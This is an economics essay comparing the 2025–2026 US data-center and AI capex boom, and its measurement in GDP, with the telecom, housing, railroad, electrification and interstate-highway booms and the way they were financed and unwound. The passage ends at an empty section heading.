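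Analysts subtract imports from investment in different ways. Soto and colleagues give computer imports less weight because some of the machines go to households and don't count as business investment. *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026), a post on the economics blog Econbrowser, compares all investment in information equipment and software with imports of computers and semiconductors. It finds that the two roughly cancel, except in the second quarter of 2026. Including semiconductors makes the subtraction larger.

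Any "share of growth" can also mislead when growth is close to zero. The BEA put growth in the last quarter of 2025 at an annual rate of 0.5%, so the Fed economists' gross contribution of 0.75 points was 150% of growth and their net contribution was 28%. The most famous figure of this kind has the same problem. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, reports Furman's calculation that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of growth in early 2025, though they were only 4% of GDP. Furman warned at the time that the economy would probably still have grown without AI. He said interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower, and growth elsewhere might have made up about half the loss.

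Apollo's *Similar Contribution to GDP Growth From Consumer Spending and Data Center Investments* (2025) also used gross figures, and reported that the two contributed equally in the first half of 2025. It subtracted imports from neither figure. Households buy imports too, but they spend mostly on services such as rent and health care, which are largely domestic, so subtracting imports would reduce the data-center contribution much more.

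### Which official categories capture data centers

The national accounts have no line for AI. Soto and colleagues point to two official series that together cover most of a data center. The Census Bureau's monthly series on data-center construction spending is a clean measure of the buildings but excludes the machines. The BEA's "computers and peripheral equipment" series includes the servers, but also computers used elsewhere, such as office laptops.

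Furman and Epoch AI both account for the laptops by treating only spending above the 2015–2022 trend as data-center spending. A Federal Reserve paper by Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues used a similar method, and Epoch AI says they checked the official computer series against the plans of individual projects. The method underestimates AI spending if firms cut back on ordinary computers to pay for AI, because the old trend is then too high a baseline, and overestimates it if firms replace many office machines at once.

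Networking equipment is harder to count, because the official category mixes data-center switches with mobile-phone and broadcasting equipment. Furman includes communications equipment, and Epoch AI builds its own estimate from market research. Soto and colleagues leave communications equipment out but include power facilities, many of which serve other customers. These choices are all reasonable, but they mean that two careful estimates of "AI investment" can differ even before imports are subtracted.

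### How the accounts record chips

The national accounts treat the purchase of a finished server as investment in equipment. A chip bought separately is an intermediate input, so it counts toward final spending only as part of the product it goes into. Fortune (2025) reported a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI had added about $160 billion to US output since 2022, of which official GDP showed only $45 billion. Briefly's *AI's economic boost isn't showing up in GDP* quotes the bank's explanation that the accounts subtract imported chips from GDP but don't count their use in AI systems as investment.

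Statisticians could miss AI servers in official investment data if a cloud company bought chips and built the servers itself. This cannot be true of most AI hardware today, because official investment in computers has nearly tripled since 2023, to about $400 billion a year.

Epoch AI identifies a different gap involving Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips. Nvidia pays contractors such as TSMC in Taiwan to make the chips, then sells them abroad to server makers. In Epoch AI's hypothetical example, Nvidia pays $10,000 to have a chip made and sells it for $40,000 to a server maker, which charges an American data center $50,000. Nvidia's share of the value is $30,000.

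| | What GDP should record | What it does record |
|---|---|---|
| Investment by the data center | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Exports (Nvidia's share of the value) | +$30,000 | 0 |
| Imports | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| US output | +$30,000 | 0 |

The export is missing because no chip leaves the United States when Nvidia makes the sale, so customs has nothing to record. TSMC also doesn't pay for the design, so there is no license fee to count. The BEA confirmed to Epoch AI that neither customs documents nor other sources provide the necessary information on such sales. International guidelines call for countries to record them as exports, but the BEA took five years to implement the last major update to those guidelines.

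Epoch AI uses Nvidia's American operating profit as a stand-in for the missing value and estimates that official figures have understated US growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the past year. This is as large as the whole direct contribution Furman finds over more than two years, and it supports Klein's suspicion of an undercount. But the 0.3 points can't all be attributed to spending on American data centers, because Nvidia also earns profits on chips that end up in other countries.

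If the hyperscalers canceled a large order of Nvidia chips, Nvidia's profits would fall, along with the taxes and dividends it pays in the United States, but measured GDP would barely fall. The BEA's other measure of output, gross domestic income, adds up wages, profits and taxes instead of spending, so it includes Nvidia's profits. But it has its own errors, such as income that people hide from the tax authorities, and its early estimates are subject to larger revisions.

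### Price adjustment and the latest revision

Real investment in computers is hard to measure because a server may be far more powerful than one sold at the same price last year. Statisticians treat an improvement in quality as a fall in price, so real investment grows faster than the dollars spent. Adjusting for quality can make a large difference. In *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), Korinek and McKelvey estimate that American spending on AI computing grew by over 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while quality-adjusted AI output grew by over 2,000% a year. The second figure depends on judgments about how much models and algorithms have improved, and it does not measure AI's contribution to GDP.

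Fiori and colleagues found that import prices for computers and semiconductors have recently started to rise after decades of decline, so some of the growth in capex buys no additional computing power. Knightley allows for this by deflating chip imports with a price index for electronic components, which makes the real increase in imports smaller and the net contribution of AI larger. The accuracy of the result depends on how closely that index matches the one the BEA uses for investment. If measured import prices rise faster than measured investment prices, the same server will count for more as an investment than as an import, and the difference will appear as US output.

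Simply subtracting one inflation-adjusted series from another causes a similar error. Econbrowser's *AI Related Imports Flattens Out, Investment Decelerates* (2026) warns against it when relative prices have changed, and notes that import prices for computers rose about 15% faster than software prices in a year. A safer method is to multiply each category's share of GDP in current dollars by its real growth rate. In the BEA's first estimate for the third quarter of 2026, investment in computers grew at an annual rate of 37.4%. At about $400 billion a year, computers are 1.2% of GDP, so:

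1.2% × 37.4% ≈ 0.45 percentage points

This is the gross contribution, and if imports rose in step with investment, little of it would remain.

The latest figures, from 25 November, show how much price data can affect the results. The BEA raised its estimate of third-quarter growth from 3.4% to 4.3%. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the change to consumer spending and to stronger business investment in software and the AI buildout. IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026) cites the BEA as saying that software made up much of the investment revision, mainly because the agency had received revised producer prices. To that extent, the revision reflects the same dollars buying more software rather than companies spending more than the BEA first thought.

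Imports rose again in the quarter. According to a Chinese news report, *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* (牛, 2026), net exports took 3.2 percentage points off growth, about 2.6 of them because of imports. These figures cover all foreign trade, so they don't measure AI imports alone, but they show how large the correction can be in a quarter when companies buy heavily from abroad.

Slok wrote the note giving the 65% share six days before this revision, which raised growth over the first three quarters of 2026 from about 2.0% to about 2.25%. If AI's contribution stayed at 1.3 percentage points, its share of growth would fall to 58%. But the revision to software also raises AI's contribution, so the new share could be higher or lower than that.

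Changes of this size are common. BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026), a page that lists the year's releases, gives four successive figures for first-quarter growth: 2.0%, 1.6%, 2.1% and 2.5%. The estimate for second-quarter growth rose from 1.5% to 2.2%. EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Probe After U.S. Q3 GDP Growth Revised to 4.3%* (2026) reports that the third-quarter revision was large enough that President Trump called for an investigation and alleged that the change was deliberate. The BEA will publish its next third-quarter estimate on 23 December.

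## Modern statistics: the telecom and housing booms

Two American investment booms are recent enough to have good annual figures. In the late 1990s, telecom companies laid fiber-optic cable across the country to carry internet traffic, and in the following decade builders put up houses at a rate not seen since the 1950s. The telecom boom ended in a mild recession, and the housing boom ended in the worst one since the 1930s. The February chart book compares the hyperscalers with telecom, and in August Slok added housing.

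### The ten telecom companies

In the February chart, Slok and colleagues compare the hyperscalers' capex, as a share of GDP, with that of ten companies from the dot-com years: AT&T, Verizon, WorldCom, Global Crossing, Level 3, XO, Williams, Cisco, Nortel and Nokia. The list is odd because it includes equipment makers and foreign companies but omits large American operators such as Sprint, Qwest and BellSouth. Cisco, Nortel and Nokia made the equipment that network operators bought, and their own capex went on things like factories and laboratories. Their counterparts today are chip companies such as Nvidia, which are not among the five hyperscalers. Nortel was Canadian and Nokia is Finnish, so some of the telecom total has little to do with the United States. "AT&T" is also ambiguous, because SBC, another phone company, bought the old AT&T in 2005 and took its name.

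*The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*, Doms's 2004 study for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, provides a better total. It adds up the capex of publicly traded telecom service companies, which was $47 billion in 1995, $121 billion in 2000 and $49 billion in 2002. US GDP was about $10.3 trillion in 2000, so the peak was 1.2% of GDP.

The choice of companies affects the headline comparison. The World Bank's *Boom, bang, bust in technology investments* (2026), part of that year's World Development Report, cites Slok and colleagues for the claim that hyperscaler capex of 2% of GDP is more than double the telecom peak. This implies a telecom peak below 1%. But the same passage gives Doms's total of $121 billion, which makes 2% only 1.7 times the peak. Both ratios can be right if the ten companies spent less than the whole industry, but the industry total is the one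 that matters for the economy.

The chart also lines up the two periods so that 2000 sits above 2025 and 2001 above 2026. Since telecom spending peaked in 2000, a reader could easily conclude that the hyperscalers' spending was about to fall. Slok and colleagues give no reason for the 25-year gap. Capex actually rose faster in 2026 than analysts had forecast.

Telecom was only one part of the technology boom. According to Doms, American businesses invested $401.6 billion in computers, software and communications equipment in 2000, or 3.9% of GDP. A column published by Advisor Perspectives (2025) in October compared many such measures and found that they supported very different conclusions. It concluded overall that AI spending mattered a great deal but was not yet quite the force that technology and telecom had been in the late 1990s. The five companies' capex has roughly doubled since the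 column appeared, so its conclusion is out of date for telecom alone and at least doubtful for technology and telecom together.

### Slok's August note

Slok based his note of 6 August 2026 on a new forecast by analysts that hyperscaler capex would be roughly 3% of GDP in every year from 2027 to 2029, up from 0.3% in 2019 and 1.4% in 2025. He then compared the three booms by level, change in share of GDP, and speed.

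| | Data centers | Telecom | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest share of GDP | 3.1% (2027, forecast) | 1.2% (2000) | 6.6% (2005) |
| Rise in share, percentage points | 2.5 (2023–2027) | 0.4 (late 1990s) | 2.2 (mid-1990s to 2005) |
| Fastest rise, points a year | 0.85 (2025–2027) | about 0.15 | 0.5 (2002–2005) |

Data-center spending as a share of GDP is more than twice the telecom peak and a little under half the housing peak. Slok gives more weight to changes in the share, since those are what affect growth, and data centers rank first of the three by that measure.

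Data centers' lead over housing in the second row is small and depends on the starting year. DBnomics' *Table 1.1.10. Percentage Shares of Gross Domestic Product* (2025), a copy of the BEA's official series, puts housing investment at 4.4% of GDP in 1996, which gives Slok's rise of 2.2 points. Starting a year earlier gives 2.4 points, and starting from the low of 1991 gives 3.0, although part of that was a recovery from recession. Starting in 2019 also raises the data-center figure, to 2.8. It seems fairest to call this measure a tie. For telecom, Doms's totals imply a rise of nearly 0.6 points between 1995 and 2000, which is more than Slok's 0.4 but still far below the others.

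The speeds are simple to check:

data centers: (3.1 − 1.4) ÷ 2 = 0.85 points a year

housing: (6.6 − 5.1) ÷ 3 = 0.5 points a year

The first is 1.7 times the second, which Slok rounds up to "twice as fast" in his title. When he wrote the note, this result depended entirely on the forecast. Between 2023 and 2025, the last years with complete data, the hyperscalers' share rose from 0.6% to 1.4%, or 0.4 percentage points a year, which is slower than housing at its fastest.

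Most of the forecast rise has since happened. Data-center spending is about 2.5% of US GDP for 2026, up 1.1 percentage points in a year. Housing's share never rose by much more than half a point in a year during its boom. Slok's comparison of how fast the two shares grew is therefore stronger now than when he made it.

The flat part of the forecast is more doubtful. By Slok's own reasoning, a constant share would end most of the boost to growth in 2027. Neither earlier boom leveled off like that. Telecom spending fell by more than half within two years of its peak, and housing stayed within a tenth of a percentage point of its peak for only three quarters. The forecast may be flat simply because analysts have little information about 2028 and 2029.

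### Adjusting for geography, coverage and imports

Housing investment is domestic by definition, while the hyperscalers' capex is worldwide. If 55% to 70% of that capex is spent in the United States, as assumed earlier, the figure falls from 3.1% of GDP to between 1.7% and 2.2%. The telecom total needs a much smaller correction. Doms found that official data on the industry's domestic capex usually came to about 90% of the company total, probably because some of the companies also built abroad. This lowers the telecom peak to 1.1% of GDP. With both corrections, the hyperscalers' capex is 1.6 to 2 times the telecom peak, rather than 2.6 times.

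The difference in coverage has the opposite effect. The housing figure includes every new home, whoever builds it, as well as home improvements and real-estate brokers' commissions. The hyperscaler figure covers only five companies. The Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, notes that AI-related investment can also include chip factories and the new computers and software that businesses buy because of AI. It found that chip factories accounted for much of the early rise in such investment after 2022. A total that included these items would be more comparable to the figure for a whole sector like housing, but it would require many more judgments about what counts as AI.

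Imports make the largest difference, and they undermine Slok's reason for preferring the change in share. Furman's import shares, discussed in the previous section, were about 10% for construction and 75% for data centers including their equipment. Housing's rise of 2.2 points therefore added about 2 points of GDP in American output, if its import share was similar to that of other construction. For data centers, the same calculation starts with a rise of 2.5 points:

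2.5 × (55% to 70% spent in the US) × (25% not imported) ≈ 0.3 to 0.4 points

By this estimate, the housing boom added roughly five times as much to US output as the data-center boom, which is slightly larger in gross terms. Counting Nvidia's profits on chips made abroad, which Epoch AI thinks GDP mostly misses, would narrow the gap. But Slok's conclusion that data centers are "the bigger capex cycle" holds only for the money the companies spend, not for how much of GDP depends on that spending, which is what matters in a recession.

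### Rates of decline

Slok ends the August note by warning that a boom building at 0.85 points a year "can unwind at a similar pace". The telecom and housing booms both unwound much faster than they had built up.

Slok reports that housing fell from 6.2% of GDP in early 2006 to 3.0% at the end of 2008. In the DBnomics series, the share peaked at 6.7% in late 2005, was 6.2% in the second quarter of 2006, and ended 2008 at 3.1%. By either set of figures, the decline averaged about 1.2 percentage points a year, more than twice as fast as the fastest rise. The steepest twelve-month fall was 1.4 points, from early 2007 to early 2008.

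Telecom was even more lopsided. With GDP of about $7.6 trillion in 1995 and $10.9 trillion in 2002, Doms's totals give this pattern:

| Year | Telecom capex, $ billion | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 47 | 0.6% |
| 2000 | 121 | 1.2% |
| 2002 | 49 | 0.45% |

The share rose by about 0.11 percentage points a year for five years. It then fell more than three times as fast, by about 0.37 points a year, and lost the entire gain within two years.

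A plausible reason for the difference is that a shortage of permits, crews, materials or loans can slow a boom, while canceling an order takes only a decision. Frightened lenders also tend to refuse many borrowers at once. The decline is milder in the first few months because it rarely makes sense to abandon a half-finished building.

If hyperscaler capex reached 3.1% of GDP and then fell in the same proportion as telecom, it would be 1.2% two years later, a loss of nearly 1 point a year. Two cases are not much to base a forecast on, and by the import arithmetic above, much of the loss would fall on factories in Asia. Still, Slok's figure of 0.85 points a year is closer to a moderate case than a worst case.

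### How the telecom boom was financed and how it ended

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened American phone markets to more competition, and new companies rushed to build networks. Doms calls the industry "the poster child of overinvestment". Many people in it believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Later research put traffic growth closer to a doubling every year, which was still very fast but not enough to fill so many cables. The World Bank compares the 100-day claim with more recent estimates of growth in demand for computing power.

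Newcomers such as Global Crossing and Level 3 had too little revenue to pay for national networks, so they sold shares and bonds. The World Bank puts the industry's debts at about $1 trillion at the time of the crash. Columbia University economist Noam (2006) gives a similar figure but specifies that it is worldwide, so it should not be compared with US GDP alone. Some of the money went to wireless frequency licenses rather than equipment. In *What Investment Patterns across Equipment and Industries Tell Us*, a 2004 study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, McCarthy blames part of the damage on companies that paid too much for these licenses.

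McCarthy also used the companies' investment rate to estimate how optimistic they must have been. This rate is a year's investment in equipment and software divided by the stock of it that an industry already owns. For telephone companies, it stayed between 15% and 20% through the 1980s and mid-1990s, then reached almost 33% in 2000, the highest since 1948. In McCarthy's model, an investment rate that high made sense only if the companies expected their real profits to grow by 8.7% to 10.1% a year, compared with 3.5% before the surge. That was extraordinarily fast growth to expect in a mature industry whose wires already ran to nearly every American home.

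Share prices began to fall in 2000, and by 2001 investors would no longer finance companies that were losing money. The World Bank reports that only 2.7% of fiber-optic lines were in use in 2002 and that 23 telecom companies went bankrupt. The largest was WorldCom, whose bankruptcy was then the biggest in American history. WorldCom had recorded more than $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as capex in 2001 and early 2002 to inflate its reported profits. It is one of the ten companies in the February chart, so the telecom line for those years may be too high unless Slok and colleagues used corrected accounts. According to Noam, telecom shares lost $4 trillion in value worldwide, capital investment halved, and the industry stabilized only in 2004.

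The damage spread to equipment makers and then to the wider economy. Doms estimates that telecom companies cut their spending on information technology by $22 billion in 2001, more than two-thirds of the fall in such spending that year. McCarthy calculates that falling investment in equipment and software took 0.8 percentage points off GDP growth in the four quarters of 2001. The economy grew by 0.1% over those quarters, then by 2.9% over the next four. The recession lasted eight months, and Slok calls it the mildest since the Second World War.

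Some of the technology spending of the 1990s was sound. Doms compared actual investment with the predictions of a Federal Reserve model in which businesses buy more computers as computers get cheaper. The model explained most of the growth up to 1998. Real investment then rose 20.5% in 1999, against a predicted 14.7%, and fell 7.8% in 2001, when the model predicted a 7.9% rise. The excess came late and was concentrated in a few industries. Doms's findings are less reassuring about 2026, because component prices have recently been rising.

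### How the housing boom was financed and how it ended

Households paid for the housing boom mostly with borrowed money. American mortgage debt roughly doubled between 2000 and 2007. Lenders made loans to people with poor credit or no proof of income, then sold many of the loans to investment banks, which bundled them into bonds. Rising house prices hid the risk for a while, because homeowners who could not make their payments could sell at a profit or refinance.

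The Federal Reserve raised its interest rate from 1% in mid-2004 to 5.25% in mid-2006, about when house prices stopped rising. Borrowers who had counted on refinancing began to default. Builders were left with unsold homes and stopped starting new ones.

Housing investment fell from an annual rate of $905 billion in early 2006 to $383 billion in the second quarter of 2009, according to *All Domestic Sectors; Gross Fixed Investment, Residential Equipment and Structures, Transactions* (2026), a table from FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data service. Even without adjusting for inflation, it did not pass its old peak until the second half of 2020. DBnomics' *Residential (line 41)* gives inflation-adjusted declines of 7.5% in 2006, 18.7% in 2007, 24.2% in 2008 and 21.7% in 2009, which compound to a loss of 55% over the four years.

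No other spending of the same size took housing's place. In *Housing as a Share of GDP* (2016), the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a Washington think tank, estimated that the gap between housing investment at its peak and in 2016 still amounted to more than $500 billion a year in missing demand. The estimate gives an idea of how much other spending the economy needed, though the peak was hardly a healthy level to return to.

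The recession lasted from December 2007 to June 2009. GDP fell by about 4%, and unemployment reached 10%.

### Why 2008 was so much worse than 2001

Slok attributes the difference to the size of the two declines. Housing's fall of 3.2 points "is what made that recession severe", while telecom's much smaller reversal led to a mild one. The official shares of GDP give this some support when business investment and housing are combined.

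| Share of GDP | 2000 | 2003 | 2006 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business investment | 14.6% | 12.0% | 13.0% | 11.5% |
| Housing investment | 4.7% | 5.6% | 6.1% | 2.5% |
| Both | 19.4% | 17.6% | 19.1% | 14.0% |

In these DBnomics figures, total investment fell by 1.8 points after 2000 and by 5.1 points after 2006. A bigger drop should cause a worse recession.

But telecom companies account for little more than a quarter of the first bust, in which business investment of all kinds fell by 2.6 points between 2000 and 2003. McCarthy found that the cuts in 2001 went well beyond telecom, and that the industries that had invested most heavily during the boom generally cut the most. The total fall was not much smaller than the 3.2-point fall in the housing bust, yet the recession was mild. One reason is that home building rose at the same time and offset some of the decline. The Federal Reserve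 had cut its interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001, which made mortgages cheaper.

Timing is a more serious problem for Slok's explanation. Housing investment fell by 2.5 points between late 2005 and the end of 2007, about 60% of its total decline up to the spring of 2009, yet the economy kept growing. At the end of 2008, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (2008) estimated that GDP had grown at an annual rate of 2.8% in the second quarter of that year and shrunk at a rate of 0.5% in the third. By then consumer spending and business spending on equipment were falling as well as housing. In the fourth quarter, GDP shrank at an annual rate of more than 8%. Construction fell no faster in that quarter than it had in 2007, so something else must have made the recession so deep.

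The missing part is debt. Suppose a family buys a house for $300,000 with $30,000 of its own money and a $270,000 mortgage. If the price falls by 20%, the house is worth $240,000, which is $30,000 less than the family owes. The family has lost its down payment, cannot refinance, and is likely to spend less on everything else. American house prices fell by more than a quarter on average, so millions of families were in this position, including many with no connection to the building industry.

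Banks had borrowed even more heavily in relation to their own money. Take a bank with $100 of loans and bonds, $95 of which it has borrowed and $5 of which belongs to its shareholders. If it loses $2 on mortgages, it has $98 of assets and $3 of its own money. To get back to $5 for every $100 of assets, it must either raise new money from investors, who are frightened, or shrink:

$3 ÷ 5% = $60

A loss of $2 can thus force the bank to call in or sell $38 of loans and bonds. When many banks do this at once, the prices of the assets they sell fall, which causes more losses. Even businesses outside homebuilding then cannot borrow.

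In September 2008 the US government took over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two largest buyers of American mortgages, and the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. Lenders could not tell which other banks held bad mortgage bonds, so they stopped lending to most of them. By December the Federal Reserve had cut its interest rate almost to zero. Because the crisis had come from mortgages, the Fed could not revive the economy by encouraging people to take out more of them, as it had in 2001.

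The telecom crash also destroyed a great deal of wealth, but most of the loss fell on shareholders, who were poorer but usually didn't owe anyone money as a result. Telecom bondholders lost money too, and banks wrote off some loans, but the losses were not large enough to make the big American banks doubt one another. Credit remained available to most of the economy.

Economists still disagree about whether indebted households or panicking lenders did more harm in 2008. Under either explanation, a fall in construction became a severe recession because of who had borrowed and who stood to lose. Slok's three measures (level, change in share and speed) don't show who has borrowed or who would bear the losses. Two booms of 3% of GDP can match on all three measures, but one that banks finance with short-term loans is much more dangerous than one that companies finance from their own profits.

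## Reconstructed history: railroads, electrification and highways

Articles often compare AI spending with American railroad construction, but they disagree about which was bigger. Popular tables put railroad construction at about 6% of US GDP at its peak, more than twice what the five hyperscalers are spending in 2026. Van Nieuwerburgh ranks the AI buildout above the railroads, even though the projected average for AI is only a little over 3%. Both rankings can be right, because the 6% describes one exceptional year and Van Nieuwerburgh's railroad figure is a 25-year average. But economists estimated both railroad figures long afterward from patchy records, and the errors are large enough to change the ranking.

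### Estimating GDP before 1929

Official US GDP figures begin in 1929. Rhode and Sutch, in *Estimates of National Product Before 1929*, trace nearly all the earlier estimates to the economist Simon Kuznets. Kuznets started from the federal censuses of agriculture and manufacturing, which recorded what farms and factories had produced in 1869, 1879 and every tenth year after that. He filled in the years between censuses using partial records, such as the output of certain goods.

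Suppose the censuses imply a GDP of $7 billion in one year and $9 billion ten years later, and iron production is the only yearly record for estimating the years between. If iron output jumps and then collapses, estimated GDP will also rise and fall, even if farming and shopkeeping were steady throughout the decade. The economist Christina Romer argued that the usual series exaggerates the ups and downs largely for this reason. Other economists disagree, and nobody can settle the argument without new records.

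Long averages are far more reliable than figures for single years. Kuznets published the earliest figures only as ten-year averages because the annual ones "did not seem sufficiently reliable as annual measures to warrant presentation". Robert Gallman, a student of Kuznets who revised the series, never published annual figures either, and did not attempt them for most of the 1860s. According to Rhode and Sutch, most experts regard all annual estimates for years before 1909 as unfinished.

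### The railroad peak

The spending figures in the railroad ratio come mainly from Ulmer's *Capital in Transportation, Communications, and Public Utilities* (1960), which estimates how much American railroads invested in each year from 1870. Federal regulators collected such figures only after 1911, so for earlier years Ulmer used reports that the companies had filed with state commissions. Because copying them out was expensive, Ulmer took a sample for about every third year, covering between 20% and 70% of the industry, and estimated the missing years from changes in the miles of track in use.

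The series has three booms, each followed by a collapse:

| Peak year | Investment, $ million | Later low | Investment, $ million | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1871 | 420 | 1876 | 104 | 75% |
| 1881 | 440 | 1885 | 150 | 66% |
| 1893 | 433 | 1896 | 48 | 89% |

The October 2025 Advisor Perspectives column divided Ulmer's figures by GDP estimates from MeasuringWorth, a website of historical economic data. Railroad investment was nearly 6% of GDP near the start of the period, averaged 2.4% in the 1870s and 1880s, and was 0.3% in the depression after 1893. So the high and low figures in circulation can come from the same series. In a March draft of his paper, Van Nieuwerburgh also gives 2.4%, as the average for 1865 to 1890, but names no source. His period begins five years before Ulmer's series, in a decade for which Gallman would not estimate yearly GDP.

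The popular 6% figure seems to have reached most readers through several intermediaries. Tunguz, in *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, lists railroads at 6.0% of GDP in 1870 and cites Ulmer via an investment firm. Tunguz says the table's figures are for peak years, but the early peak in Ulmer's series is 1871, when investment was a tenth higher than in 1870. Willison (2025) quotes an estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky that, as of July 2025, AI capex as a share of GDP was around 20% of the railroad peak. The five hyperscalers' spending, at 2.5% of GDP, is already more than 40% of that peak, although part of it goes abroad.

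Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, gives a lower peak of $400 million a year, or nearly 5% of GDP. The difference from 6% comes mostly from the GDP estimate, which is a little over $8 billion in Ahamed's figures but only about $7 billion in the 6% calculation. That uncertainty of about $1 billion is enough to change the railroad share by almost a percentage point.

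Ulmer did not trust the estimates for single years. Ulmer tested the method on 1912–1928, when real data existed, by using the data for only every fourth year. The estimates for the other years were wrong by 12% on average and by 46% in the worst case, and they moved in the wrong direction seven times out of sixteen. Nine-year averages always moved in the right direction, so Ulmer based the book's analysis on those. Track mileage was probably a better guide in the 1870s, when railroads spent more of their money on new lines. Even so, investment from 1870 to 1878 averaged $225 million a year, a little over half the 1871 peak.

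Fishlow (1966), in *Productivity and Technological Change in the Railroad Sector, 1840–1910*, found "serious defects" in Ulmer's series, which also affect the averages. Nineteenth-century railroads usually recorded the cost of replacing a worn-out locomotive as a running expense, so these purchases never appeared in the accounts that Ulmer used. Fishlow calculated that Ulmer had missed well over $1 billion of investment between 1870 and 1910, and perhaps as much as $1.6 billion, which is more than 10% of the total. If the missing investment was spread evenly, the 2.4% average should be about 2.7%.

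Fishlow also found that Ulmer's yearly pattern was unreliable. In 1892, for example, the series shows investment rising sharply, although railroads opened less than half as much track as the year before. Some of these errors got into GDP estimates because Gallman used Ulmer's railroad figures in the national total and only later replaced them with a version based on Fishlow's work.

Railroad spending averaged roughly 2.5% to 3% of GDP over two decades and perhaps reached 5% or 6% in its peak year. Columbia Business School, where Van Nieuwerburgh teaches, confused the average with the peak in its summary of the March draft. It described the projected AI average of 2.8% as "larger than the railroad boom at its peak", but the peak was about twice that.

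### Railroad investors and the crash of 1873

Stock markets were small in the 1870s, and Ahamed estimates that railroads raised more than three-quarters of their construction money by selling bonds, many of them to Europeans. A company can skip a dividend, but it can go bankrupt if it misses an interest payment. By late 1872, barely 100 of about 350 railroad companies were paying dividends. Many had built lines that duplicated each other or crossed thinly populated country.

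The crash began with a single railroad, the Northern Pacific, which was to run from Lake Superior to the Pacific coast. Jay Cooke, the best-known banker in the United States, had promised to raise $100 million for it. War between France and Prussia had unsettled European investors, and by early 1873 he had raised only $14 million. Cooke then lent the railroad his depositors' money, which they could withdraw at any time. When the big New York banks stopped lending to Cooke on 18 September, his bank closed, and the New York Stock Exchange suspended trading for ten days. Within two years, a third of the country's railroad bonds had stopped paying interest.

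On Ulmer's figures, railroad investment fell from over 5% of GDP in 1871 to less than 1.5% in 1875, or about 1 percentage point a year, close to the pace of the housing bust after 2005. More than half of the drop had come by 1873, and the panic began only in September of that year, so construction may have been slowing before Cooke failed. The exact timing is doubtful, however, because of how Ulmer estimated single years.

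The tracks remained, and most of the companies survived, often after bankruptcy and under new owners. Railroad building revived within about half a decade. ITIF (2020), a technology-policy think tank, summarizes a study that found US GDP in 1890 would have been 24.8% lower without railroads, because they let businesses reach distant markets and use their resources better. This is a high estimate. In the 1960s, the economic historian Robert Fogel put the gain at only a few percent, arguing that canals and wagons could have carried much of the freight.

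Even on the high estimate, most of the benefit went to farmers, manufacturers and their customers. The bondholders of 1873 received none of it when their interest payments stopped. Later investors also lost money at times, even though the industry was by then mature and useful. Global Financial Data's *The Growth of Railroads in the United States* reports that railroad shares lost over 90% of their value between 1929 and 1932, when the firm's railroad index fell below its level of a century earlier.

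Britain's railway mania of the 1840s provides a check on the American peak because the British figures come from separate records. Historians put British railway construction at close to 7% of national income in 1847. This makes a US peak of 5% or 6% easier to believe, although Britain's national income for those years is also a reconstruction.

British investors mostly bought shares rather than bonds. They paid a small deposit and owed the rest whenever the company called for it, so an investor who had put down £10 might owe another £90. The companies made their largest calls in 1847, during a financial crisis, and many shareholders had to sell other assets to pay. Railway shares lost more than half their value between 1845 and 1850. Evidently a boom can ruin investors without much debt if they have promised money they do not have. Companies never built about a third of the lines Parliament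 had approved, but those they did build still carry much of Britain's rail traffic.

### Electrification

Van Nieuwerburgh puts electrification at an average of 1.1% of GDP from 1905 to 1925, again without a source. Ulmer's data on power companies suggest a lower figure. They invested about $125 million in 1907, when GDP was a little over $30 billion, and about $715 million a year from 1923 to 1927, when it was around $90 billion:

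1907: $125 million ÷ $32 billion ≈ 0.4%

1923–1927: $715 million ÷ $90 billion ≈ 0.8%

An average of 1.1% is hard to get from these numbers unless it includes spending by others, such as factories that bought electric motors or cities that electrified their streetcars. Including that spending would be reasonable, but the AI projection leaves out the nearest equivalent of the motors, the computers and software that ordinary businesses buy to use AI. The comparison would therefore make electrification look larger relative to AI.

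Private companies built most of the power system and sold bonds and shares to the public to pay for it. In the 1920s, holding companies bought local utilities and borrowed against them in several layers, so a small fall in a utility's profits could wipe out the owners at the top. The largest failure was Samuel Insull's group in 1932, and hundreds of thousands of shareholders lost their money. The power stations kept running because people still used electricity during the Depression. Companies had mostly skipped the countryside as unprofitable, and in the mid-1930s only about one farm in ten had electricity. Federal loans paid for many of the lines to the rest.

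### The interstate highways

Interstate spending should be easier to measure, because official GDP figures existed by then and the government recorded its spending. Van Nieuwerburgh gives an average of 1.6% of GDP from 1956 to 1973, and Tunguz gives a peak of 2.0% in 1964. Both figures look too high for the interstates alone.

Official GDP for 1956 to 1973 totals about $14 trillion, so a 1.6% share would be roughly $230 billion. The government's final estimate, made in 1991, put the cost of the entire system at about $129 billion. Even if all of that had been spent by 1973, it would have averaged only 0.9% of GDP. Tunguz's figure is too high for a similar reason. It amounts to $142 billion in today's money for 1964 alone, while The Daily Star's *AI dreams crash into stark $7tn reality* puts the whole system at about $500 billion in today's money, spread over more than three decades. Both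 shares probably cover all road building, in which case "interstate highways" is the wrong label.

Taxpayers financed the highway system. The federal government paid about 90% of the cost, mainly from fuel taxes, and the states paid the rest. The project ran far over budget and took much longer than planned. That would have bankrupted a private company with bonds to repay, but drivers kept buying fuel, so tax revenue kept coming in. No investors lost their savings, no crash followed, and the roads are still heavily used.

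### Van Nieuwerburgh's projection

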